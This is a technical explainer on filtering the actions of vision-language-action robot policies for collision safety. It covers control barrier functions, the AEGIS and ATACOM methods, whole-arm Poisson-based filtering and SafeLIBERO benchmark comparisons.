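# Real-time safety filtering of vision-language-action policy outputs

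## What a vision-language-action model sends to the robot, and what a safety filter does with it

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes in camera images, the robot's own state and a written instruction such as "put the bowl on top of the cabinet", and outputs motions for the robot to carry out. Developers usually start with a model pretrained on images and text. They then fine-tune it to imitate recorded robot demonstrations, as *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes. Two common examples are π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, and the openly available OpenVLA. Such models can follow instructions in scenes that were not in their training data, but they have no built-in guarantee that the arm will avoid collisions.

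A safety filter is a layer between the model and the motors. It passes safe motions unchanged and replaces unsafe ones, usually with the nearest safe motion. It works while the robot is running and doesn't require retraining the model. Control engineers built such filters for cars and other machines well before VLAs existed. Most work on filtering VLAs dates from late 2025 and 2026, and nearly all of it concerns a robot arm at a table.

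### One control cycle

Each cycle starts with an observation, which consists of one or more camera images, the joint angles and the instruction. The policy (whatever chooses the robot's actions, here the VLA) turns this into an action. On the simulated tabletop tasks that most of this research uses, an action is seven numbers. Three move the end-effector (the gripper at the tip of the arm), three rotate it, and one opens or closes it. The numbers describe small displacements or velocities, which a low-level controller converts into joint motion. Other systems send velocities to the joints directly.

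A modern VLA outputs a sequence of future actions, called an action chunk, in each call. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, write the chunk as A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, …, a_{t+H−1}] and call H the prediction horizon. The robot carries out the first s of these actions, then takes a new observation and calls the model again. The execution horizon s is at most H and often about half of it. Chunking lets one call to a slow network supply many actions, and it also reduces the build-up of small errors, as Agouzoul (2026) notes in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*. However, the policy does not observe the scene while the robot works through a chunk, so a long execution horizon makes the robot slow to react, while a short one makes its motion jerky because successive chunks may follow different plans.

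Black and colleagues cite a figure of 46 milliseconds for π0, the predecessor of π0.5, to process its inputs on a high-end consumer graphics card, before it generates any actions. The robot needs a new command every 20 milliseconds, so many systems compute the next chunk while the arm is still executing the previous one.

The layers of a real system run at very different rates. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, and Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, both called the policy 15 times a second on a Franka arm whose low-level controller ran 1,000 times a second. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, put two further layers in between:

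| Layer in the system of Wilkinson and colleagues | Rate |
|---|---|
| Policy call, returning 16 actions | 10 Hz |
| Map of occupied space, from cameras and laser scanners | 40 Hz |
| Safety filter | 150 Hz |

These gaps are the reason to filter individual actions as well as chunks. A human hand moving at one metre per second covers 10 cm between policy calls at 10 Hz, but only 2.5 cm between map updates. A filter that reads the map can therefore respond to the hand before the next policy call.

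### How flow matching produces a chunk

Many current VLAs, π0.5 among them, generate chunks by flow matching. The procedure begins with a chunk of pure random noise, A⁰, of the same size as the chunk it will become. A trained network v then looks at the noisy chunk, the observation o and a progress variable τ that runs from 0 to 1, and returns a direction in which to push every number in the chunk. The system takes a small step in that direction and asks again:

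A^{τ+1/n} = A^τ + (1/n) · v(A^τ, o, τ)

After n such steps, called denoising steps, the noise has become a usable sequence of actions. Because the starting noise is random, the same observation can lead to different chunks. If some demonstrations passed an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the policy may do either, and each of these distinct ways of doing the task is called a mode. A safety mechanism can also intervene on the intermediate chunks, before the actions are final, though the basic filter checks only the finished chunk.

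### The filter as an operator

Huang and colleagues describe the safety filter as an operator 𝕊 that takes the current state s and the action a proposed by the policy, and returns an action to execute:

a_𝕊(t) = 𝕊(s(t), a(t))

The action the policy proposes is called the nominal action. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, divides the safety filter into a monitor that evaluates each proposed command and an intervention that replaces the unsafe ones. *Safety with Agency* (2025), which builds a filter for human racing drivers, uses much the same definition, and nothing in the filter depends on where the nominal action came from.

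To judge an action, the filter needs a definition of "safe". The designer supplies a function h(x) of the physical state x that is positive when the robot is clear of danger, zero at the edge and negative beyond it. For collisions, h can be the distance between a simple shape enclosing the gripper and another enclosing the obstacle. The safe set is then

C = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}

and the aim is to make C forward invariant: a robot that starts in C stays in C at all later times.

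Checking that h is positive right now does not achieve this. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls it the fundamental problem of safety-critical control that an action which breaks no rule at present can still lead to a state from which nothing prevents the failure. A heavy arm moving fast, one centimetre from a glass, is still in the safe set. A control barrier function (CBF) deals with this by limiting how fast h may fall:

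ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here u is the action, ḣ is the rate of change of h under that action, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the obstacle, the right-hand side is a large negative number, so the condition allows almost any motion. At the boundary, the right-hand side is zero, so h may not decrease.

Hu and colleagues set α(h) = 10h in their simulations. If h is the distance in metres, the gripper may approach an obstacle at up to 0.5 m/s from 5 cm away, at up to 0.1 m/s from 1 cm away, and not at all on contact. If the gripper always moves at the limit, the distance shrinks as h(0)·e^(−10t), which approaches zero but never reaches it. If the gripper heads straight for the obstacle at 0.2 m/s, the filter does not correct it until it is 2 cm away. With a smaller multiplier, braking would start earlier and be gentler, but the robot would also slow down in space that was free.

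To apply the condition to an action, the filter needs a model of how actions move the robot. The standard form is ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes the motion without any input and g the effect of the input. The condition is then linear in u, so finding the closest safe action is a quadratic program (QP), a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve very quickly:

u_safe = arg min_u ‖u − u_nom‖²  subject to  ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

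The filter chooses the action that satisfies the barrier condition and is nearest to the nominal action, which is the one the policy proposed. If the nominal action already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

Suppose the gripper is 1 cm from a milk carton and the policy commands 0.2 m/s towards it and 0.1 m/s sideways. With α(h) = 10h, the permitted approach speed is 0.1 m/s. The QP reduces the speed towards the carton to 0.1 m/s and leaves the sideways velocity unchanged, so the gripper starts to slide past. If the command had been straight towards the carton, the gripper would have slowed and stopped just short of it. The QP does not compute a path around the carton, and it contains no information about the task.

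The mathematics holds only under conditions that a real robot may not meet. In Wilkinson and colleagues' formal definition, h is a control barrier function only if every state has some action that satisfies the inequality, and for moving obstacles ḣ includes an extra term for the obstacle's own motion. Such an action may not exist, because motors have speed limits and an obstacle can approach the arm faster than the arm can retreat. *Physical AI* lists fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, so that the filter knows where things are, along with feasible corrective actions and a fallback for when the optimisation fails. The guarantees in this field's papers depend on such assumptions, above all that the obstacle lies inside the shape used to represent it.

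Two other classical families of filter check safety further into the future. A predictive filter, such as the one in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021), uses a model of the system to check in real time whether the system can still be kept safe after the desired input, and modifies the input if not. Reachability analysis, as explained in *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026), computes for every state the smallest safety margin the robot would have over time under the best possible policy, V(x) = max_π min_t ℓ(x_t), where ℓ(x_t) is the margin at time t. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 are those from which the robot can stay safe indefinitely.

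### SafeLIBERO and the three rates

Most of these filters are tested on the same benchmark, SafeLIBERO. Hu and colleagues built it alongside AEGIS, their CBF filter for VLAs. It adapts LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks on which many VLAs are trained and tested, but which is of little use for studying collisions because its objects rarely get in the arm's way. SafeLIBERO uses 16 LIBERO tasks, four from each of the suites Spatial (which varies the layout), Object (the thing to pick up), Goal (the command) and Long (which chains several steps). Each task has two versions with everyday objects added as obstacles. Level I puts the obstacle close to the target object, and Level II puts it across the path of the motion. Each of the resulting 32 scenarios is run for 50 episodes in randomised positions, for a total of 1,600. The simulated arm receives 20 commands a second and has 300 steps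 to finish, or 550 in the Long suite.

Three rates score the results:

- The collision avoidance rate is the share of episodes with no collision.
- The task success rate is the share of episodes in which the robot completes the task in time.
- The safe success rate is the share of episodes in which it does both.

A collision does not end an episode, so a policy can score high on collision avoidance and low on task success, or the reverse. A robot that never moves scores 100% on collision avoidance. A robot that sweeps the milk carton off the table and then delivers the bowl counts as a task success. When Wilkinson and colleagues ran π0.5 without any filter, it completed 49.1% of episodes and avoided collisions in 23.1%, but did both in only 18.3%, so more than six in ten of its successes involved hitting something. Hu and colleagues did not report this combined figure, the safe success rate,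 but most later work does. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), which also adds moving obstacles, uses it as the primary measure because it captures both safety and competence.

Scores from different papers are not exactly comparable, even on this shared benchmark. Unfiltered π0.5 avoids collisions in 17.1% of episodes according to Hu and colleagues and in 23.1% according to Wilkinson and colleagues, who changed the collision test and slightly altered the success criteria. Some evaluations also leave out perception. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) takes obstacle positions directly from the simulator, which isolates control quality but excludes a major source of error on a real robot.

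### Why not train the policy to be safe?

A policy trained by imitation on collision-free demonstrations should not be expected to avoid obstacles if the demonstrations never show avoidance. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on 200 demonstrations per task in which obstacles stood on the table but never in the way. They then tested the models on a real arm with an obstacle on the direct path. The robot collided in all 80 runs, although it still finished the task in 30 to 70% of them, depending on the task and the model.

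Demonstrations that do show the arm going around obstacles help, but many collisions remain. On one of the two tasks, π0.5 trained on such data and run without a filter avoided collisions in 65% of episodes with familiar obstacles and 35% with unfamiliar ones. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a separate benchmark with large-scale synthetic collision-free data, also finds that more diverse data makes execution safer but does not fully solve the problem.

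The more serious alternative is to make safety part of the training objective. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, did this for simulated household robots that navigate rooms and fetch objects. Their method uses reinforcement learning, in which the policy improves by trial and error. Each unsafe event, such as a collision or contact with a hot stove, adds to a cost, and training maximises expected reward J_r subject to a limit b on expected cumulative cost J_c. A multiplier λ turns the constraint into a penalty that grows while the policy exceeds its limit:

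min_θ max_{λ≥0} [−J_r(θ) + λ·(J_c(θ) − b)]

where θ stands for the weights of the network. Compared with FLaRe, a method that trains for task success alone, this cut the cumulative cost by 83.58% and raised task success by 3.85%. Much of the benefit survived changes in colour, lighting and materials. When the researchers made the tasks practically impossible, the safety-trained policy ran up an average cost of 2.20 per episode while FLaRe's reached 71.68.

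These results are good and come without a loss of competence, but they do not guarantee safety. Zhang and colleagues set the limit b at 20% of FLaRe's cost, so the constraint allows some violations, and it applies to the average over episodes rather than to each one. On the hardest task, the average cost was still 8.08 per episode. Hu and colleagues object on these grounds that training treats safety as a soft objective. They add that it takes a lot of computation and is hard to apply to an existing model. Tayal and Nambi share the first complaint but respond by improving the training. They use a learned reachability function to decide, state by state, whether the policy should learn to do the task or to get out of danger. Across five environments, this lowered the cost by an average of 57% relative to SafeVLA and raised the task success rate by 0.13. Because the reachability function is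 an estimate, they report measured safety and do not claim to have proved it.

Unlike a trained policy, a safety filter needs accurate geometry and calibrated cameras. Its distance function describes some hazards poorly, such as a knife balanced on the edge of a table. The filter can also push the arm into positions absent from the policy's training data, where the policy may be unable to continue the task.

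*SafeDojo* (2026) directly compares the AEGIS filter with several kinds of reinforcement learning. Each was applied to the same version of OpenVLA, which had been fine-tuned on collision-free SafeLIBERO demonstrations. The SafeDojo method trains the policy inside a learned video simulator. All training used Level I scenes only.

| Method | Task success, Level I | Safe success, Level I | Task success, Level II | Safe success, Level II |
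|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no safety training | 52.12% | 39.00% | 52.12% | 43.38% |
| AEGIS filter | 32.38% | 28.50% | 33.13% | 30.50% |
| SafeVLA training | 54.25% | 45.00% | 56.50% | 49.50% |
| SafeDojo training | 64.50% | 53.25% | 57.00% | 49.62% |

On these figures, training clearly works best, and the filter does worse than no protection at all, even on safe success. But the filter did make collisions less common among completed tasks. Judging by the gap between the two success columns, about 12% of the filtered policy's successes on Level I included a collision, against 17% for SafeDojo and 25% for the unprotected policy. The filter also prevented a great many tasks from being completed.

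This result may not generalise far. The researchers who ran the comparison were proposing a training method, and the trained policies had practised on Level I. That practice may explain why SafeDojo's lead over the unprotected policy in safe success shrinks from 14 points to 6 on Level II. Hu and colleagues, who were proposing a filter, found that the same AEGIS raised the task success of π0.5 from 57.8% to 67.5%, because an arm that does not knock things over is less likely to block its own way to the target.

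## Correcting one action at a time

AEGIS (Hu et al., December 2025) applies the CBF quadratic program to each action just before the robot executes it, to keep the gripper from hitting one chosen obstacle. It adds to the standard program a way to get the function h from camera images. Several later filters extend AEGIS or use it as a baseline.

### From camera images to two ellipsoids

At the start of an episode, a vision-language model receives the instruction and an image of the scene, and names the most dangerous object other than the robot, such as "red milk carton". An object detector uses the name to draw a box around the object in the image, and depth data from two viewpoints turn the pixels in the box into a cloud of points in space. To clean the cloud, AEGIS drops points outside the workspace, then the 20% farthest from the centre, and then everything except the largest cluster.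 It then fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses all the remaining points.

A second ellipsoid, with half-widths of 6, 12 and 11 cm, encloses the gripper and moves with it. An ellipsoid needs only a centre, an orientation and three lengths, so the calculation takes little compute. But ellipsoids fit boxes loosely, since the smallest ellipsoid around a box is √3 times as wide as the box along each axis. A milk carton 7 cm wide therefore gets an ellipsoid about 12 cm wide, and the filter keeps the gripper out of 2.6 cm of free space at the middle of each side.

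The distance between two ellipsoids has no simple formula, and the filter also needs its rate of change. AEGIS uses a workaround from *Collision Avoidance for Ellipsoidal Rigid Bodies with Control Barrier Functions* (Funada, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2023), which places a plane touching the gripper's ellipsoid at one point. The distance from this plane to the obstacle's ellipsoid has an exact formula, and AEGIS uses it as h. If h is positive, the plane separates the two bodies, so they cannot overlap. A badly placed plane gives too small a value, sometimes a negative one even when the bodies are well apart, so the method keeps rolling the plane around the gripper's ellipsoid in the direction that increases h. Funada and colleagues proved that the largest value any plane can give is the true distance, so an imperfect plane makes the filter more cautious than necessary but not less safe.

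The position of the plane becomes an extra variable in the QP. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, extends AEGIS and writes out the program it inherits. For one obstacle and one gripper ellipsoid, and without the weights, it is

min over u, ż of ‖u − u_nom‖² + ‖ż − ż_nom‖²  subject to  a_u·u + a_z·ż + 10h ≥ 0

where z is a unit vector that fixes where the plane touches the gripper's ellipsoid, and a_u and a_z give the change in h as the gripper moves and as the plane rolls. The program can meet the constraint partly by rolling the plane to a better place, which costs the robot nothing. Once the plane is in the best place, rolling it gains nothing more and only the motion of the gripper counts. The examples below assume this. With a single constraint, the program takes well under a millisecond to solve.

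### A worked example

In the simulations of Hu and colleagues, the gripper moves according to ṗ = 0.2u, so a command of u = 1 means 0.2 m/s. Suppose the policy repeatedly commands u = 1 straight at the milk carton, with α(h) = 10h and 20 commands a second as before. The gap h then shrinks at a rate of 0.2u, and the barrier condition becomes

−0.2u ≥ −10h,  or  u ≤ 50h

with h in metres. The limit falls to 1 at a gap of 2 cm. A full-speed step lasts 0.05 seconds and covers 1 cm.

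| Step | Gap before | Limit on u | Executed u | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 cm | 2 | 1 | 3 cm |
| 2 | 3 cm | 1.5 | 1 | 2 cm |
| 3 | 2 cm | 1 | 1 | 1 cm |
| 4 | 1 cm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 cm |
| 5 | 0.5 cm | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 cm |
| 6 | 0.25 cm | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 cm |

Once the gap shrinks to 2 cm, it halves at every step. Half a second later it is 0.02 mm, far smaller than the error of any depth camera. The filter's only built-in safety margin is the looseness of the ellipsoids.

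The continuous formula would leave 61% of the gap after each step (e^(−0.5)) instead of 50%. The difference arises because the gripper keeps the same speed for the whole step, although the limit falls as it gets closer. In general, with a step of length Δt,

h after the step = (1 − αΔt) · h before the step

where α is now simply the multiplier, here 10. In AEGIS αΔt is 0.5. If it were 1, the gripper would touch the obstacle after a single step at the limit. If it were larger, the gap would become negative, and the gripper would hit the obstacle even though every command had satisfied the constraint at the moment the QP was solved. A designer who wants later braking, and so raises α to 30, needs at least 30 commands a second. Conversely, if AEGIS kept α = 10 but filtered only five times a second, a gripper 2 cm from the carton would be allowed to move 4 cm before the next check.

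This problem is well known in control engineering. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) points out that it is easy to construct cases where a controller that is safe in continuous time becomes unsafe when a computer executes it in steps. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024) explains that this happens because the filter certifies only the first instant of each step. One remedy is to bound how much ḣ can change within a step and tighten the constraint accordingly, which rules out some safe motions. Another is to write the condition for discrete steps, as *Your Model Already Knows* does with h(t+1) ≥ (1 − γ)h(t) and γ ≤ 1. Here γ corresponds to αΔt, so the definition already includes the bound αΔt ≤ 1.

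AEGIS needs no extra tightening when the gripper only translates. Measured from a fixed plane, h changes in exact proportion to the movement, and the true distance is never smaller than h. So if αΔt is at most 1 and the arm moves as commanded, the gap stays open throughout the step. When an elongated gripper rotates, h is not proportional to the angle it turns through, and a straight-line prediction can overestimate the gap. The first version of AEGIS allowed only translation. The revised version also handles rotation but avoids collisions less often in that setting (68.9% of episodes against 77.9%), though there is no evidence that prediction error caused the drop.

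### Sliding past and stalling

Let n be the direction from the gripper to the obstacle, perpendicular to the separating plane. For a translating gripper, the QP has a solution that fits on one line:

u_safe = u_nom − max(0, n·u_nom − 50h) · n

The term n·u_nom is the part of the command that points at the obstacle. The filter subtracts whatever exceeds the limit and leaves the rest of the command alone. A command to move away always passes unchanged. (When the QP may also rotate the gripper, it spreads the correction over both kinds of motion, for example by turning the gripper's narrow side towards the carton.)

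In the earlier example of a glancing approach to the carton, the filter halves the gripper's speed towards the carton and keeps its sideways speed. As the gripper moves along the ellipsoid, the direction n turns, so less of the command points at the carton and the gripper slides past.

A command to move straight at the ellipsoid has no sideways component for the filter to preserve, so the gripper stops at the ellipsoid's edge. If the policy keeps proposing the same motion, the filter cancels it each time, and the robot stays safe but makes no progress.

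Control theorists had found such resting points before anyone applied these filters to VLAs. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, studied controllers that combine a barrier with a term that drives the system to a goal. They showed that a resting point on the edge of the unsafe set can be stable even with one convex obstacle, so the system returns to it after a small push. If the obstacle is round and the target lies behind it, a small sideways offset grows and the gripper moves around the obstacle. If the obstacle is much wider than it is deep and the target is close behind, the gripper returns to the resting point because the sideways part of any command aimed at the target points back toward it.

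Unlike a fixed controller of this kind, a VLA generates each new chunk from a fresh image and fresh random noise, so a new chunk may happen to lead round the obstacle. A stall can therefore end by chance, but the filter does nothing to end it. It is unclear how often stalls occur. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, episodes averaged 258 steps with AEGIS and 261 without it, which would be surprising if the filter regularly left the arm stuck until time ran out.

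Park, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*, try to supply the missing route. Their method adds up the displacements in the current action chunk to predict the gripper's path. If the path enters the obstacle's ellipsoid, the method constructs a detour on the left and another on the right. Each has three waypoints, at which the gripper enters the detour, leaves it and rejoins the original path. A score rewards clearance and progress, penalises length and deviation from the policy's path, and so picks a side. The QP then gets a second term in its objective:

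min ‖u − u_nom‖² + λ‖u_xyz − u_route‖²  subject to the same barrier condition

Here u_xyz is the translational part of the action, and u_route points to the next waypoint. Since the barrier remains a hard constraint, the pull toward the waypoint can move the gripper sideways but cannot push it into the obstacle.

The gain over AEGIS was small. Safe success on SafeLIBERO rose from 47.19% to 49.69%, a difference of about eight episodes in 320. The rate rose by nearly 14 points in the Object suite and fell by 6 in the Goal suite. The overall gain may be small because stalling causes few of AEGIS's failures, or because two fixed detours are a crude remedy for it.

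### What the collision theorem assumes

Hu and colleagues prove that, with AEGIS, no part of the gripper will ever collide with the obstacle if the safety assessment is accurate, the point cloud is cleaned precisely, and the two ellipsoids completely enclose the obstacle and the gripper. The gap h is positive at the start, and the QP enforces ḣ ≥ −α(h) at all times. By Nagumo's theorem, a classical result about when a system can leave a set, h never becomes negative. The ellipsoids and the bodies inside them therefore never overlap.

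AEGIS still collided in 31% of simulated episodes. Hu and colleagues attribute this mainly to perception errors rather than the control method. In these cases, the vision-language model identifies the wrong object, the detector puts it in the wrong place, or the cleaning step removes too many points and leaves the ellipsoid too small. They add that other parts of the arm, which the filter does not constrain, sometimes hit things.

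The theorem covers only one obstacle. That is enough for SafeLIBERO, where each scene has one designated hazard, but on a cluttered table the gripper could avoid a milk carton and hit the glass next to it. If the model mistakenly names the object that the robot is supposed to pick up as the obstacle, the filter will keep the gripper away from it.

One baseline in *Your Model Already Knows* helps show how much these errors matter. It imitates AEGIS but takes the obstacle's outline from the simulator, so it can't choose the wrong object. With static obstacles, it still collided in about 21% of episodes on average, ranging from 4% to 36% depending on the suite and the level. The comparison with AEGIS's 31% collision rate is rough because the two filters differ in detail, but it suggests that finding the right object would prevent perhaps a third of the collisions, and that perception explains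 less of the remainder than Hu and colleagues suppose.

**Full enclosure.** The ellipsoid encloses the points that remain after cleaning, which may not cover the whole object. The cameras miss hidden surfaces, and discarding the farthest 20% of points removes the extremities first, such as the neck of a bottle or the handle of a mug. The ellipsoid's loose fit makes up for some of this, but the filter lets the gap shrink to a fraction of a millimetre, so the gripper can hit any part that sticks out of the ellipsoid. Park and colleagues inflate the obstacle's ellipsoid, which adds some tolerance but reduces free space.

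Because h covers only the gripper, it can stay positive for a whole episode while the forearm knocks the carton over. *Your Model Already Knows*, whose filter also covers only the gripper, reports occasional upper-arm and elbow collisions. A grasped object is unprotected too, unless it fits inside the ellipsoid.

**Commands that the arm follows.** The proof needs this condition, although the theorem does not list it. The QP assumes that the gripper moves at exactly 0.2u, but the low-level controller follows the command with some error. *Your Model Already Knows* notes that a safe command for the simplified gripper is safe for the real arm only up to that tracking error. In the last row of the table above, a 2 mm error is enough to cause a collision.

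Agarwal gives a fuller list of conditions for the extended version of AEGIS. The list adds a fixed hazard, exact knowledge of the robot's state, execution in continuous time, and a QP that always has a solution. The last condition is easy to meet with one static obstacle, because standing still satisfies the constraint whenever h is not negative. But the constraints can conflict when the filter guards several parts of the arm against a moving hazard. If the filter then finds no safe motion, Agarwal's implementation logs the event and executes the policy's original action, which leaves the robot unprotected. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* makes an emergency stop instead. Agarwal therefore treats the measured fall in collisions as an empirical result and claims no guarantee for the deployed system, and it is sensible to read AEGIS's results the same way.

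### Restricting the action space instead

In *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models*, published nine months before AEGIS, Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) applied a different safety module to the output of Octo, an openly available general-purpose robot policy. The module uses ATACOM, a method from research on reinforcement learning with real robots. ATACOM treats the policy's output as coordinates in a space that contains only safe actions, so it needs no correction step like the one in AEGIS, which finds the safe action nearest to the policy's output.

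Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, set out the mathematics. The designer writes each safety rule as k(s) ≤ 0, where s is the state of the robot. For a collision, k can be minus the gap. The method then adds a slack variable μ, which measures how much room is left:

k(s) + μ = 0,  with μ ≥ 0

All pairs of s and μ that satisfy this equation form a surface, the constraint manifold. A robot that moves along the surface stays safe, provided μ never becomes negative. To keep μ from becoming negative, the method sets its rate of change to σ(μ)·u_μ, where u_μ is an artificial control input and σ is an increasing function with σ(0) = 0. As μ approaches zero, it can shrink only more and more slowly, so it never reaches zero.

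Moving along the surface means that k(s) + μ stays constant. For a robot that moves only when commanded, this requires

J · [u_s, u_μ] = 0,  with  J = [J_k G, σ(μ)]

where u_s is the robot's actual command and J_k G is the effect of that command on k. The solutions form what mathematicians call the null space of J. ATACOM computes a set of basis vectors B for this space and executes the robot's part of B·u, where u is the policy's output. Whatever numbers the policy produces, the result lies in the null space. Two further terms compensate for motion that the robot does not control, such as an approaching obstacle, and pull the robot back if it has broken a constraint. All this takes a few matrix operations and no optimisation. It does require that the robot has at least as many independent motions as there are constraints at their limit.

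A robot moving along a line towards a wall shows the effect. Here J = [1, σ(μ)], and the robot executes a fraction σ/√(1 + σ²) of whatever velocity the policy commands. The choice σ(μ) = 50μ makes the method agree with AEGIS close to the wall:

| Gap | Command 1 towards the wall: AEGIS | Command 1 towards the wall: ATACOM | Command 1 away from the wall: AEGIS | Command 1 away from the wall: ATACOM |
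|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 1 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 cm | 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 1 cm | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 cm | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.24 |

ATACOM starts slowing the robot earlier and does so smoothly, but it also scales down gentle commands that were already safe. At 1 cm, AEGIS leaves a command of 0.2 towards the wall unchanged, while ATACOM reduces it to 0.09. A steeper σ distorts the actions less but requires a higher control rate, for much the same reason that AEGIS needs αΔt to stay below 1.

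The drawback in the table's last column is that a robot close to an obstacle has trouble moving away from it under ATACOM. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fixes this by checking whether an action would bring the robot closer to a constraint's limit and, if not, switching that constraint off for the step. The original guarantee still holds because this restores only actions that were already safe. ATACOM then treats retreating motions as the QP does.

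Tölle and colleagues tested the original version on a physical robot playing air hockey. They fine-tuned Octo on demonstrations from an expert that did not use ATACOM, and the module then filtered the joint velocities. Its constraints required the end of the arm to stay on the playing surface, the rest of the arm to stay clear of the table and the joints to stay within their range. Octo alone broke these constraints badly, even though its demonstrations were safe, and the violations grew with further fine-tuning. Adding the module eliminated the violations, and the robot scored more often. Liu and colleagues also proved that if the disturbances and modelling errors are bounded, the amount by which the robot can violate a constraint is bounded too. AEGIS's theorem does not include this guarantee.

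This is a cleaner safety result than AEGIS's, but the problem is easier because the table and joint limits are fixed and known in advance, so the module needs no camera to find them. Tölle and colleagues acknowledge that writing constraints by hand for every scene is demanding, and suggest that vision-language models might do it instead. AEGIS uses one to do this for a single obstacle. ATACOM does not solve stalling either, because the executed command fades to zero as the gripper nears an obstacle head-on.

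## Protecting the whole arm and the held object

AEGIS guards only the gripper, which leaves the forearm, the elbow and any carried object exposed. A carried object hangs below the fingers, so it can hit an obstacle that the gripper clears by 2 cm. AEGIS partly allows for this by using a longer gripper ellipsoid for some objects. Zhen, Jo and colleagues (2026) note in *WBAG* that the ellipsoid's half-length is 11 cm by default and 20 cm when the robot handles orange juice, milk or alphabet soup. A person has to choose the longer shape in advance, and it doesn't account for how the object sits in the gripper.

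Agarwal found that guarding the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper cut collisions on SafeLIBERO from 31.31% to 25.19% of episodes, using the same perception and controller. Task success did not change significantly. The elbow and upper arm remained unguarded.

Protecting the elbow is harder for a filter that corrects gripper motions, because those motions do not fully determine how the elbow moves. A Franka arm has seven joints, one more than it needs to place the gripper at a given position and angle, so the elbow can swing while the gripper stays still. Agarwal's filter assumes that the arm uses the smallest joint velocities that produce the commanded gripper motion. The simulated controller may use different velocities, so the filter only approximates how the links will move.

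VLPSA (Wilkinson et al., September 2026) avoids this problem by setting the joint velocities itself. It covers the whole arm and whatever the gripper holds.

### From depth sensors to a smooth safety function

VLPSA uses a map of occupied space instead of a list of obstacles. In the hardware version, two laser scanners and two stereo cameras measure the distance to nearby surfaces, and the software divides a cube 1.5 m wide into 1 cm cells. Each cell has a score for how likely it is to be occupied. The score goes up when a sensor detects a surface in the cell and down when it detects one behind the cell. Any cell with a score above a threshold counts as an obstacle, so the filter also protects the glass next to the milk carton. An object detector finds the object to be picked up and the place to put it, and the software clears both from the map because the filter would otherwise block the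 task.

The filter then needs a function h on this map. Distance to the nearest obstacle is the natural choice, but its gradient jumps wherever the nearest obstacle changes, and the barrier condition depends on the gradient. Bahati, Bena and Ames (2025), in *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments*, proposed solving Poisson's equation on the free space instead:

∂²h/∂x² + ∂²h/∂y² + ∂²h/∂z² = f,  with h = 0 on every obstacle surface

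where f is a smooth function that the designer picks and that is negative everywhere. The same equation describes the steady temperature in a room with heating spread throughout the air and walls kept at zero degrees. The room is warm everywhere except at the walls, and the temperature varies smoothly. Likewise, h is positive wherever space is free. If h had its lowest value somewhere in the free space, it would curve upwards in every direction there, and the left-hand side could not be negative. Bahati and colleagues also prove that h has a non-zero slope at the obstacle surfaces, so the gradient there always gives a direction away from the obstacle.

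Two parallel walls a distance L apart make a simple example. If f is a constant −c, the solution at distance x from the left wall is

h(x) = (c/2) · x(L − x)

and the barrier condition limits the speed towards the left wall to α·x(L − x)/(L − 2x) for x below L/2. The constant c cancels. With walls 20 cm apart and α = 10, the limit is 0.11 m/s at 1 cm from the wall and 0.75 m/s at 5 cm. A filter based on distance would allow 0.10 and 0.50 m/s. The two agree close to the wall, where it matters most, and the Poisson function has no kink in the middle.

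### From points on the arm to its whole surface

An arm's surface has infinitely many points, and the filter can check only some of them. VLPSA spreads sample points over the surface and evaluates the same h at each one. Every point y_i then contributes one constraint on the vector v of joint velocities:

∇h(y_i) · J_i(q)·v + ∂h/∂t ≥ −α h(y_i)

Here q is the set of joint angles. The Jacobian matrix J_i(q) converts joint velocities into the velocity of point i, and ∂h/∂t accounts for moving obstacles. The constraint is linear in v, so the problem is still a QP. VLPSA's timing test used 679 points.

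Suppose a point on the forearm is 40 cm from the axis of a joint and 2 cm from an obstacle, and turning the joint moves the point straight towards the obstacle. With α = 10, the point can approach at about 0.2 m/s, so the joint can turn at no more than 0.5 radians per second if the others stay still. The QP can also use the other joints to pull the forearm back while the gripper keeps moving. The objective penalises departures from the requested joint velocities, and a soft constraint keeps the gripper close to the path in the policy's action chunk where possible.

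These constraints protect only the sample points, so a thin obstacle could still slip between them. *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* (Wilkinson, Bahati and colleagues, 2026) solved this problem five months before VLPSA. Its method places the samples so that every point on the arm's surface is less than a distance ε from one of them, and enlarges every obstacle in the map by ε before solving Poisson's equation. If every sample stays outside the enlarged obstacles, each is at least ε from the real ones. Any other point on the surface is less than ε from some sample, so it cannot be touching an obstacle.

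The enlargement reduces free space. A link 10 cm thick needs a 14 cm gap if ε is 2 cm and a 30 cm gap if ε is 10 cm. A smaller ε requires more samples. Reducing ε from 10 cm to 5 cm raised the number of samples on a Franka arm from 30 to 121.

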